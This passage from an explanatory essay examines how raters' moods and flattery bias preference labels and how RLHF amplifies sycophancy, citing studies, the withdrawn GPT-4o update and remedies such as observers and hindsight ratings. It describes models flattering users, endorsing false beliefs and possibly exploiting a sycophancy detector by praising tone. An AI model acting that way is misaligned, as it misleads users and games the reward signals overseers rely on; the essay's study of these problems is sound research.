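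To reproduce a preference of 0.53, the reward model has to score the validating reply ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, higher than the other reply. Without the strain, it would have scored the two equally.

Checking whether raters agree with one another could miss a shift in their ratings, because raters who share the shift will agree. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to detect. Testing the reward model on more labels from the same raters doesn't help either, because a model that has learned their bias will predict those labels well.

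Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for auditing models but no data, so the 20% and 0.15 are illustrations. The evidence that annotation work is stressful comes mainly from people who moderate violent or abusive content, and it is unclear how many raters who compare replies work under similar conditions.

Flattery could shift raters' judgments in the same direction even without any strain. If only one of two replies contains a compliment, every rater who enjoys it will lean towards that reply, whatever their mood.

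### How training enlarges a small difference

When developers train the language model to earn high scores, they usually add a penalty, of strength λ, for moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting model's probability of giving each reply by e^(r/λ), where r is the reply's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An extra reward gap of 0.12 therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e^(0.12/λ). If λ is 0.1, the odds rise about 3.3 times.

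The table shows the result for several penalty strengths, for two replies that the model would otherwise give equally often.

| Penalty strength (λ) | Odds of the favoured reply multiplied by | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

With a penalty of 1, the model gives the favoured reply exactly as often as the raters chose it. A weaker penalty exaggerates their preference, so a barely noticeable preference in the labels can become the model's usual behaviour.

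However, a weak penalty also exaggerates preferences for good replies. If raters choose an accurate reply over an inaccurate one 70% of the time, the reward gap is 0.85, and with λ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the accurate reply by almost 5,000. An extra 0.12 for validation would hardly matter there, and it matters most when raters see little other difference between the replies.

### When training makes endorsement more common

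Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend this reasoning from two replies to all the replies a model might give. They consider prompts in which the user has a false belief. Let g be 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Their theorem says:

Change in the rate of endorsement = Cov(g, e^(r/λ)) / E(e^(r/λ))

Cov is the covariance and E the average, both over the replies the starting model would give. Shapira and colleagues write β for 1/λ. Training makes endorsement more common if the average value of e^(r/λ) is higher for endorsing replies than for the others, and less common if it is lower. This is different from having a higher average reward, because e^(r/λ) grows so steeply that a few replies with very high rewards can outweigh all the rest.

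Suppose the starting model corrects the user in 80% of its replies, each with a reward of 0.5. Another 10% endorse the user's belief clumsily and have a reward of 0, and the last 10% endorse it charmingly and have a reward of 0.8. Endorsing replies average only 0.4, so the reward model seems to favour correction. If λ is 1, training reduces endorsement slightly, to just under 20%. But if λ is 0.1, endorsement rises to 72%, because the model learns to give the charming replies.

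The theorem also implies that training has nothing to amplify if the starting model never endorses the false belief. Training can change a model much more if the model corrects the user only some of the time.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the rewards back to the raters' labels. Only comparisons between an endorsing reply and a correcting one can make the reward model favour either kind. The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as how often they choose each kind, because the Bradley-Terry model gives strong preferences extra weight. Suppose raters choose the endorsing reply 60% of the time in each of nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where the endorsement is absurd. They choose endorsement 54% of the time overall, yet the reward model would give correcting replies a slightly higher average score.

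To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer, or had the user challenge the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made endorsement more common on the prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the rest. This supports the idea that the reward determines whether endorsement rises or falls, although the reward favoured the truth on most of these prompts.

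### Raters who wrote the prompt

A rater may choose a reply that endorses a false belief because the reply seems kinder to the user, even if the rater knows the belief is false, or because the rater shares the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second reason will be more common when people label replies to their own prompts, and that such labels will therefore produce more sycophantic models than labels from other people.

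If the woman wrongly remembered that her brother had told their mother, she would have both reasons to prefer Reply A, because Reply B's correction would seem false to her as well as unkind. An outsider who knew the facts would have less reason to prefer Reply A. This resembles the finding that flattered people think better of the flatterer than onlookers do, but Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their conjecture.

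They also propose a correction to the reward. Whenever a reply endorses a false belief, the developer subtracts an agreement penalty, c, from its reward:

c = λ × ln(m₁/m₀), or 0 if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/λ) among the starting model's endorsing replies, and m₀ is the average among its correcting replies. In the invented example with λ at 0.1, m₁ is about ten times m₀, so c is about 0.23. Subtracting c returns endorsement from 72% to its original 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing endorsement, this one changes the trained model least.

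The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the starting model had. It also requires the developer to know which beliefs are false and to detect when a reply endorses them. A model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. For example, it might endorse the woman's message by praising its tone without mentioning the false accusation. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal when choosing the best of several replies.

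### Three datasets of preference labels

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a preference for agreement in real labels. The researchers, who work at Meta, used three datasets:

- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves.
- Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public compared replies from different models.
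- Community Alignment, in which people from five countries chose among four replies.

A language model scored how much each reply agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to an explicit endorsement, and judged whether the user's claims were valid.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
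| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of this preference was justified. When the user's factual claims were valid, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment.

For invalid claims about morality or other people, such as the woman's false accusation against her brother, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The 23.4 may be imprecise, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a figure based on little more than 100 could easily be off by 15 points.

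We would expect the large gap in Chatbot Arena if people were more lenient towards replies that endorsed their own views. But the datasets also differ in their claims, replies and rater instructions, so comparing them doesn't test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted replies that agreed when they should have corrected the user, and replies that challenged the user when they should have agreed. Their figures let us work out what raters did when only one of two replies made such a mistake.

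| Dataset | Chose the reply that wrongly agreed | Chose the reply that wrongly challenged |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

Raters mostly avoided replies that wrongly challenged the user but not those that wrongly agreed. If they had noticed both kinds of mistake and cared about them equally, all of these percentages would be well below 50%. Some of the mistaken replies may have been better in other ways, such as clarity or detail.

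Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. That seems right, since the overall preference is small and often justified. But the labels also provide little signal for a reward model to penalize undue agreement. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 58% preference rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.32, and 55% to 0.21, both larger than the 0.12 in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these labels, so their study doesn't show whether the gaps would survive training.

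Raters don't seem to always enjoy hearing that they are right, and users who wanted criticism may have rewarded it. In Chatbot Arena, when a user's claim was invalid and the prompt invited disagreement, the preferred reply was slightly less agreeable than the other, by 3.5 points.

### Sycophancy from automated judges and user profiles

Developers can also replace human raters with a language model that scores replies according to written instructions. The model can reward compliments without enjoying them if its instructions call for that.

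Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy. They didn't mention sycophancy in their request, but some of the instructions encouraged it. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect. For each, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that favoured the value and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies whose judges favoured the values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the other copies, a difference of 2.95 points. The difference was 0.34 points after ten steps and grew throughout training. It appeared for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness,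 at 6 points.

The researchers chose these values to produce an effect. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a badly worded instruction can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often developers write such instructions.

A model can also become more sycophantic without further training. Researchers gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, prompts in which users made questionable claims. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the prompt raised the average rate of undue agreement from about 22% to 29%. The increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

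The profiles were synthetic, and the researchers wrote the prompts to fit them, so the effect is probably smaller for real users. Still, no rater was involved at this stage. An assistant that remembers the woman thinks her brother is selfish may be more willing to endorse her message, even without any new training.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

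OpenAI's first report on the sycophantic GPT‑4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Such feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

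A preference label compares replies, which can cancel out the effect of a rater's good mood, but a thumbs-up rates only one reply, so the mood can raise the rating. Moods unrelated to the reply should still average out over millions of users. Users also rate replies to their own prompts, which is where Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy.

Besides adding the new signal, the update changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early view was that several may have contributed to the sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so generally. Neither report estimates how much of the problem came from user feedback.

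Approval also helped the update pass its final tests. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well. If users like agreement, a trial that measures how much they like a model will favour the same fault that their feedback helped to train. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and be willing to block a release if human testers had concerns, even when user trials looked good.

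*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Users tended to favourably rate conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. When a conversation could distort beliefs, the most common reason was sycophantic validation from the model. Severe cases of this kind were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, but the paper warns against training preference models on such ratings.

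### How much pleased raters can explain

Nobody has measured what share of sycophancy comes from raters being pleased. That would require training the same model on two sets of labels that differed only in how the raters felt. The available evidence suggests that pleased raters make some models more sycophantic but are unlikely to be the main reason some models are much more sycophantic than others.

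Before Bhattacharjee and colleagues added any profiles, the 14 models wrongly agreed with users between 0.2% and 48% of the time. The models' developers presumably all used human preferences somewhere in training, but those preferences don't have to determine what the finished model does. Differences between raters might account for some of the range, but much of it seems more likely to have come from other choices, such as how the developers combined reward signals and whether they trained against sycophancy.

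Pleasure is also only one possible reason for a rater's preference. A rater who doesn't know that a claim is false can't penalize a reply for endorsing it, even if she doesn't enjoy the reply. Another may share the user's mistake or find the agreeable reply more polite. The datasets don't record raters' reasons, so the 58% in HH-RLHF probably overstates how often pleasure decided the choice.

A rater's mood probably changes what the model learns very little, since it often influences ratings of both replies alike and varies from one rater to another. Strain that many raters share could matter more, but so far this is only a hypothesis. A verdict that raters want to hear more plausibly affects training, because it can please many of them in the same way and appears in only one of the two replies.

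Pleased raters probably contribute most to a model's sycophancy when they rate replies to their own prompts about quarrels and moral questions, and when the developer weights those ratings heavily. They probably contribute much less when the labels resemble those in Community Alignment, where raters chose the wrongly agreeing reply only about half the time. If a model became sycophantic after training on labels like those, its developer should first check the judge's instructions and the other reward signals.

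## How to measure and reduce distortion by feeling

Preference labels don't record raters' reasons, and asking for those reasons is an unreliable remedy because people are often poor at explaining their own choices.

### Asking raters what moved them

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody gave position as a reason.

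Wu tested raters of AI replies for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped your choice for the option you rejected. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. After half the comparisons, they had to explain their choice on a page that showed only the reply they had selected. In four of the 20 comparisons, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected.

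The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers never objected. In 21% of cases, their explanation drew on the reply they had rejected. In 34.5%, it drew on the reply they had actually chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to trace to either.

The 9% probably understates how many people noticed something. Nine workers who had never objected to a swap described it in a questionnaire afterwards, and some may have taken it for a fault in the website. The workers also couldn't see the two replies side by side when they wrote their explanations, and forgetting which reply you chose doesn't mean that you chose badly. But the result is a good reason not to rely on a rater's claim that a compliment made no difference.

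Testing the finished reward model may not reveal bad labels. When Wu reversed 10% of the training labels at random, the smaller of two reward models became only 0.9 percentage points less accurate at predicting raters' choices. A safer test is to change something about the reply or the rating and see whether the scores change.

### Naming the source of a feeling

The easiest change is to draw raters' attention to their mood before they score anything. A firm could ask half of its managers how their day is going before they write reviews, then compare their reviews with those of the other half. But in the 1983 study, asking people about the weather didn't change their answers on sunny days, so this method may not correct scores raised by good moods.

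A reminder can also make people discount a feeling that is relevant to their judgment. If the woman's friend called just before she read a comforting reply, a reminder of the call might lead her to think she felt better only because of the friend, when the reply also helped.

Flattery needs a different warning, because the pleasant feeling comes from the reply itself. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested banners above a chatbot that endorsed users. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Adding that it might validate users even when they were wrong lowered trust in its integrity by 0.18 standard deviations. A version that also mentioned harm to relationships and wellbeing lowered the rated quality of the replies by 0.14.

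Neither warning made people feel less understood or significantly changed how right they felt. But the 95% confidence interval for the second warning included a reduction of up to 0.20 standard deviations in how right they felt. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, so a small benefit remains possible.

The experiment can't show whether the lower quality scores were more accurate, because every participant talked to an endorsing AI. A warning might lower the scores of sound and unsound advice alike without making the scores more informative.

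### Adding observers

A developer can ask people who didn't write the request to score the same replies. If recipients give higher scores than these observers to replies that praise the recipient, but the two groups agree about other replies, being the person praised probably raised the recipients' scores. The comparison won't reveal a preference that both groups share, such as one for long answers. Observers also need the facts to judge a reply, so the woman would have to let strangers read about her family.

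An observer can judge the result of advice as well as the advice itself. Naveed and Fain had a language model grade participants' emails without knowing which version of the assistant had helped or whether an email was a first or final draft. Approval alone can fail to show large differences between assistants. In their tests, a version told to put agreement above accuracy kept the right answer under pressure only 9% of the time, compared with 60% for the unmodified model. Yet people who discussed policy with these two versions gave them similar ratings for respect, trust and satisfaction. Policy questions seldom have a single right answer, so those people had little chance to catch the agreeable version in a mistake.

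Other people's opinions can also sway automated judges. Wu had 15 language models choose between replies, then told them the other reply was much better and asked them to reconsider. Among the 13 models Wu tested without a procedural flaw, the median model switched 91% of the time. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may switch less often, but it seems wise to hide the user's opinion from an automated judge unless the task requires the judge to see it.

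Observers do the most harm when they replace recipients as judges of comfort, because they can't tell whether a reply eased the woman's distress.

### Waiting before asking again

Asking raters for a second score later shows whether a good impression lasts. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared a chatbot with a control condition. Willingness to recommend was 0.86 standard deviations higher in the chatbot group immediately afterwards, but only 0.32 higher two weeks later.

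Other impressions last longer. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 62% of people who talked to a chatbot about a breakup reported a sudden insight during the session, compared with 19% of a control group. A week later, the figures were 56% and 23% among those who answered again. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, endorsement made people more inclined to seek advice from an AI relative to friends and family, an effect that appeared early and persisted. Delay may even make flattery more effective, as it seemed to when people chose a coupon three days after reading the flattering leaflet.

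A lower score after a delay is hard to interpret. The pleasure of a compliment may have faded, or the rater may have forgotten what was good about the reply. This is a particular problem with comforting replies, because someone who no longer feels awful may not remember how much a kind sentence helped. Delay also reduces the number of answers, since some people never return, and those who do may be unusually satisfied or unusually annoyed.

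### Rating with hindsight

When raters judge advice, waiting helps most if they learn something in the meantime. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of that information without a long delay in *RLHS*. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see all of a product's features. A shopper who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, might have to ask which models had it.

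One chatbot learned from ratings given as soon as the conversation ended, and another from ratings given after a simulation had revealed whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. In both cases, a language model played the shopper and supplied the ratings. The simulated outcome didn't depend on the chatbot's claims about the product, so the second chatbot couldn't improve its score by raising false hopes.

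Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the chatbots and rate the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product. The researchers also scored how well each person had done. Buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

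| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the shopper did | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

At first, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one led shoppers to much worse decisions. This is strong evidence that immediate approval can miss bad advice and that training on hindsight can reduce the problem. But the bad chatbot made false claims about products, which isn't the same as flattering people. It is also much easier to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution than how the woman's brother will react to her message.

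Real outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose sound advice ends a quarrel 70% of the time and unsound advice 40% of the time. If the advice was equally likely to be either, learning that the quarrel ended raises the probability that it was sound from 50% to only 64%, so a developer would need results from many quarrels to judge whether the advice is generally sound.

Ratings made in hindsight also fail when people never discover their mistake. *Who's in Charge?* describes about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached. They often regretted it at once, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." But in about 50 other cases, people had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs after Claude validated them, and most still held those beliefs. They would presumably have rated those conversations highly even in hindsight.

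An easier approach is to ask raters to imagine the consequences. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had expert raters rank four anonymous pieces of advice while imagining that somebody followed each one for the next few months. This may encourage raters to look beyond a pleasant tone, but it still relies on their predictions.

### Scoring comfort and soundness separately

The capped score for mixed requests needs separate ratings of comfort and advice, but separate scales are useful even if nobody combines them. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's overall rating of a chatbot's sycophancy was unrelated to their trust in it, but some parts of the scale were related to trust. People trusted a chatbot less if they found it obsequious and more if they found it excited. Uncritical agreement had no clear relation to trust but went with higher ratings for empathy.

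More validation doesn't always seem warmer. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. The critical replies seemed least warm, but warmth didn't keep rising with each level of validation. It rose again for the most sycophantic replies about conflicts in personal relationships, where a warmth score might be most misleading.

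*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that scores sycophancy and acknowledgment separately. In one example, a team leader suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A reply can correctly explain that the missed deadline doesn't prove this and still ignore the leader's frustration. A single score for sycophancy would not reflect that fault, so a developer might make the model colder while thinking it had improved. When the researchers tested eight models in longer conversations, the models tended to give in to users, or to become cold if told to put accuracy first.

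Separate scales require little more than extra questions, but they don't guarantee separate judgments. In Feng's experiment, adding comforting sentences raised the rated quality of the same advice. People can also notice agreement without discounting it. Participants in the study by Maier and colleagues rated the AI advisers 0.63 standard deviations higher than the human ones on how much they agreed with and reassured them, but still thought the AI advice was much better.

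### Training the raters

In frame-of-reference training, a method from occupational psychology, raters practise on examples and compare their scores with agreed ones. To reduce distortion by flattery, the examples should include sound and unsound advice, each with and without praise for the rater. A rater who gave an unsound plan a high score because it came with a compliment would then see the mistake.

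General lessons about AI may not be enough to reduce distortion. *Warning labels* cites an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short course in AI literacy didn't reduce people's reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. Wu suggests having raters commit to explicit criteria before they choose, but didn't test this.

Training can't supply facts that raters have no way to check, and a developer can't train everyone who clicks a thumbs-up button. Training could also replace one error with another by teaching raters to lower scores for praise instead of ignoring it, so that sound advice scores worse whenever it includes a kind remark.

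### Varying praise and soundness independently

To find out whether praise distorts scores, researchers can write sound and unsound responses, each with and without praise, and assign people to them at random. Such experiments can reveal effects that an average would hide. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with an AI that either adopted their opinion or stayed balanced, and either complimented them or stayed neutral.

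When the AI gave no compliments, people found it more authentic if it adopted their opinion (4.09 out of 7) than if it stayed balanced (3.71), but when it complimented them, this reversed (3.55 when it agreed, 4.03 when it stayed balanced). The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the average effect of agreement was almost zero. The evidence for the reversal is modest (p = 0.033), and since neither opinion about self-driving cars was correct, the experiment can't show whether compliments make bad advice harder to notice.

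*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varied correctness, but it paired this with a confident tone instead of praise. Confident wording reduced the odds that people would detect an error in an AI's reasoning by about 39%. Their trust stayed the same, so asking them about trust would not have revealed the effect. If 60% of people would have caught a particular error, about 48% would catch it in confident wording.

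Suppose a developer runs such an experiment with people who have drafted a message about a quarrel. Someone who knows the facts decides beforehand which advice is sound. The sound advice is to send the draft in half the cases and to correct it in the other half, so that sound advice doesn't always mean criticism. The praise is about the person's writing, because praising the plan would amount to advising it.

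Recipients each see one reply and score the advice from 0 to 10, then score it again a week later, after acting on it. Observers score the same replies at the same times but don't learn what happened. These are their average scores:

| Raters and time | Sound, no praise | Sound, with praise | Unsound, no praise | Unsound, with praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients, at once | 6.5 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
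| Recipients, a week later | 6.6 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Observers, at once | 6.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Observers, a week later | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Praise raises recipients' immediate scores by 0.6 for sound advice (7.1 − 6.5) and 1.4 for unsound advice (6.4 − 5.0), an average of 1.0. Soundness raises them by 1.5 without praise (6.5 − 5.0) and 0.7 with it (7.1 − 6.4), an average of 1.1.

Praise therefore raises scores almost as much as soundness does. It also shrinks the score gap between sound and unsound advice from 1.5 points to 0.7, a change statisticians call an interaction.

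| Raters and time | Effect of praise | Effect of soundness | Change in the soundness gap when there is praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients, at once | +1.0 | +1.1 | −0.8 |
| Recipients, a week later | +0.6 | +2.0 | −0.4 |
| Observers, at once | 0 | +1.7 | −0.2 |
| Observers, a week later | 0 | +1.4 | 0 |

A week later, recipients are much better at telling sound advice from unsound, because they have seen what it led to. Observers do slightly worse than before, because they have learned nothing more and forgotten some details. Telling half of the observers how each quarrel turned out would show how much of the recipients' improvement came from knowing the outcome.

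Praise may narrow the gap between scores for sound and unsound advice without making raters less able to tell them apart, by pushing all the scores towards the top of the scale and bringing them closer together. We therefore have to compare the gap with the spread of the scores. If the standard deviation is 2 in every group and the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score for sound advice is higher than one for unsound advice about 70% of the time without praise and 60% with it. Guessing would give 50%, so praise has removed half of the raters' advantage over chance. But if praise had also reduced the standard deviation to about 0.9, the figure with praise would still be about 70%.

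The change in the gap is also the hardest effect to measure. With a standard deviation of 2, the developer would need about 30 recipients for each of the four kinds of reply to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of praise. Detecting the 0.8-point change in the gap would take about 200 recipients for each kind, or 800 in total. Real experiments have the same problem. In a preprint, Cheng and colleagues varied endorsement and warmth and estimated that a warm style reduced the effect of endorsement on rated quality by 0.39 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 0.8 to an increase of 0.1.

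If the developer subtracted 1.0 from the score of every reply that contains praise, this would remove the average benefit of praise, but it wouldn't restore the distinction between sound and unsound advice that raters failed to make. Recipients' immediate scores for advice with praise would become 6.1 if it was sound and 5.4 if it was unsound, compared with 6.5 and 5.0 without praise. The correction takes too much from the sound advice and too little from the unsound, leaving a gap of 0.7 between them, compared with 1.5 without praise.

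### The same praise in a comfort task

Suppose the developer repeats the experiment with people who feel awful and have asked only for comfort. Some replies include a sentence of praise, such as "You've been patient with him for years", and recipients again score these about one point higher, 7.0 instead of 6.0.

This time the developer also asks readers to rate their distress from 0 to 10 before and after reading. Distress falls by 2.0 points without the praise and by 2.6 with it. The praise therefore gave 0.6 points of real relief, which a fair score for comfort should reflect.

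How much of the extra point this justifies depends on how relief affects scores. Suppose that among replies without praise, each extra point of relief goes with one more point for comfort. Then 0.6 of the extra point reflects relief, and the other 0.4 comes from something else, such as gratitude or a wish to be polite. This division is rough, because if generous raters report more relief and also give higher scores, the developer will attribute too much of the increase to relief.

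Subtracting the full rating point, as a developer might do for advice, would penalize replies for comforting people. The developer couldn't detect this mistake from observers' scores if the praise didn't affect those scores.

### Choosing a method

The methods find different problems, so a developer's choice should depend on what the ratings are for.

| Method | What it helps with | What it misses | Main cost or harm |
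|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the source of a feeling | Bad moods with an unrelated cause | Most good moods, and much of flattery's influence | Raters may discount a feeling that should count |
| Adding observers | The effect of being the person praised | Comfort, and errors that observers share | A second group of raters, and less privacy |
| Waiting | Impressions that fade | Impressions that last | Lost answers and fading memories |
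| Hindsight | Advice that sounded better than it was | Mistakes people never discover | Following people up, or simulating outcomes |
| Separate scales | Kind replies with bad advice, and cold replies with good advice | The effect of comfort on the advice score | A longer questionnaire |
| Training raters | Known errors of judgment | Facts that raters can't check | Raters may start to punish praise |
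| Varying praise and soundness | The average effect of praise, and whether it hides bad advice | Which individual raters it swayed | Writing every version and recruiting many raters |

When a reply is meant to comfort, the developer should ask recipients how distressed they are before and soon after they read it. When a reply gives advice, it makes more sense to rely on observers who know the facts, and to follow up with some recipients once they have seen the results. Checking every rating would be too expensive, but an occasional experiment on a sample could show whether praise is distorting the other ratings.

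Raters can use all of these methods without ignoring their feelings altogether. Ignoring them would lose information, just as holding liking constant removed some of the credit for good work. If the woman feels uneasy when she reads in Reply A that her message was fair, she may be starting to remember that she told their mother about the quarrel herself. If she were told to set her feelings aside, she might not work out why she was uneasy.
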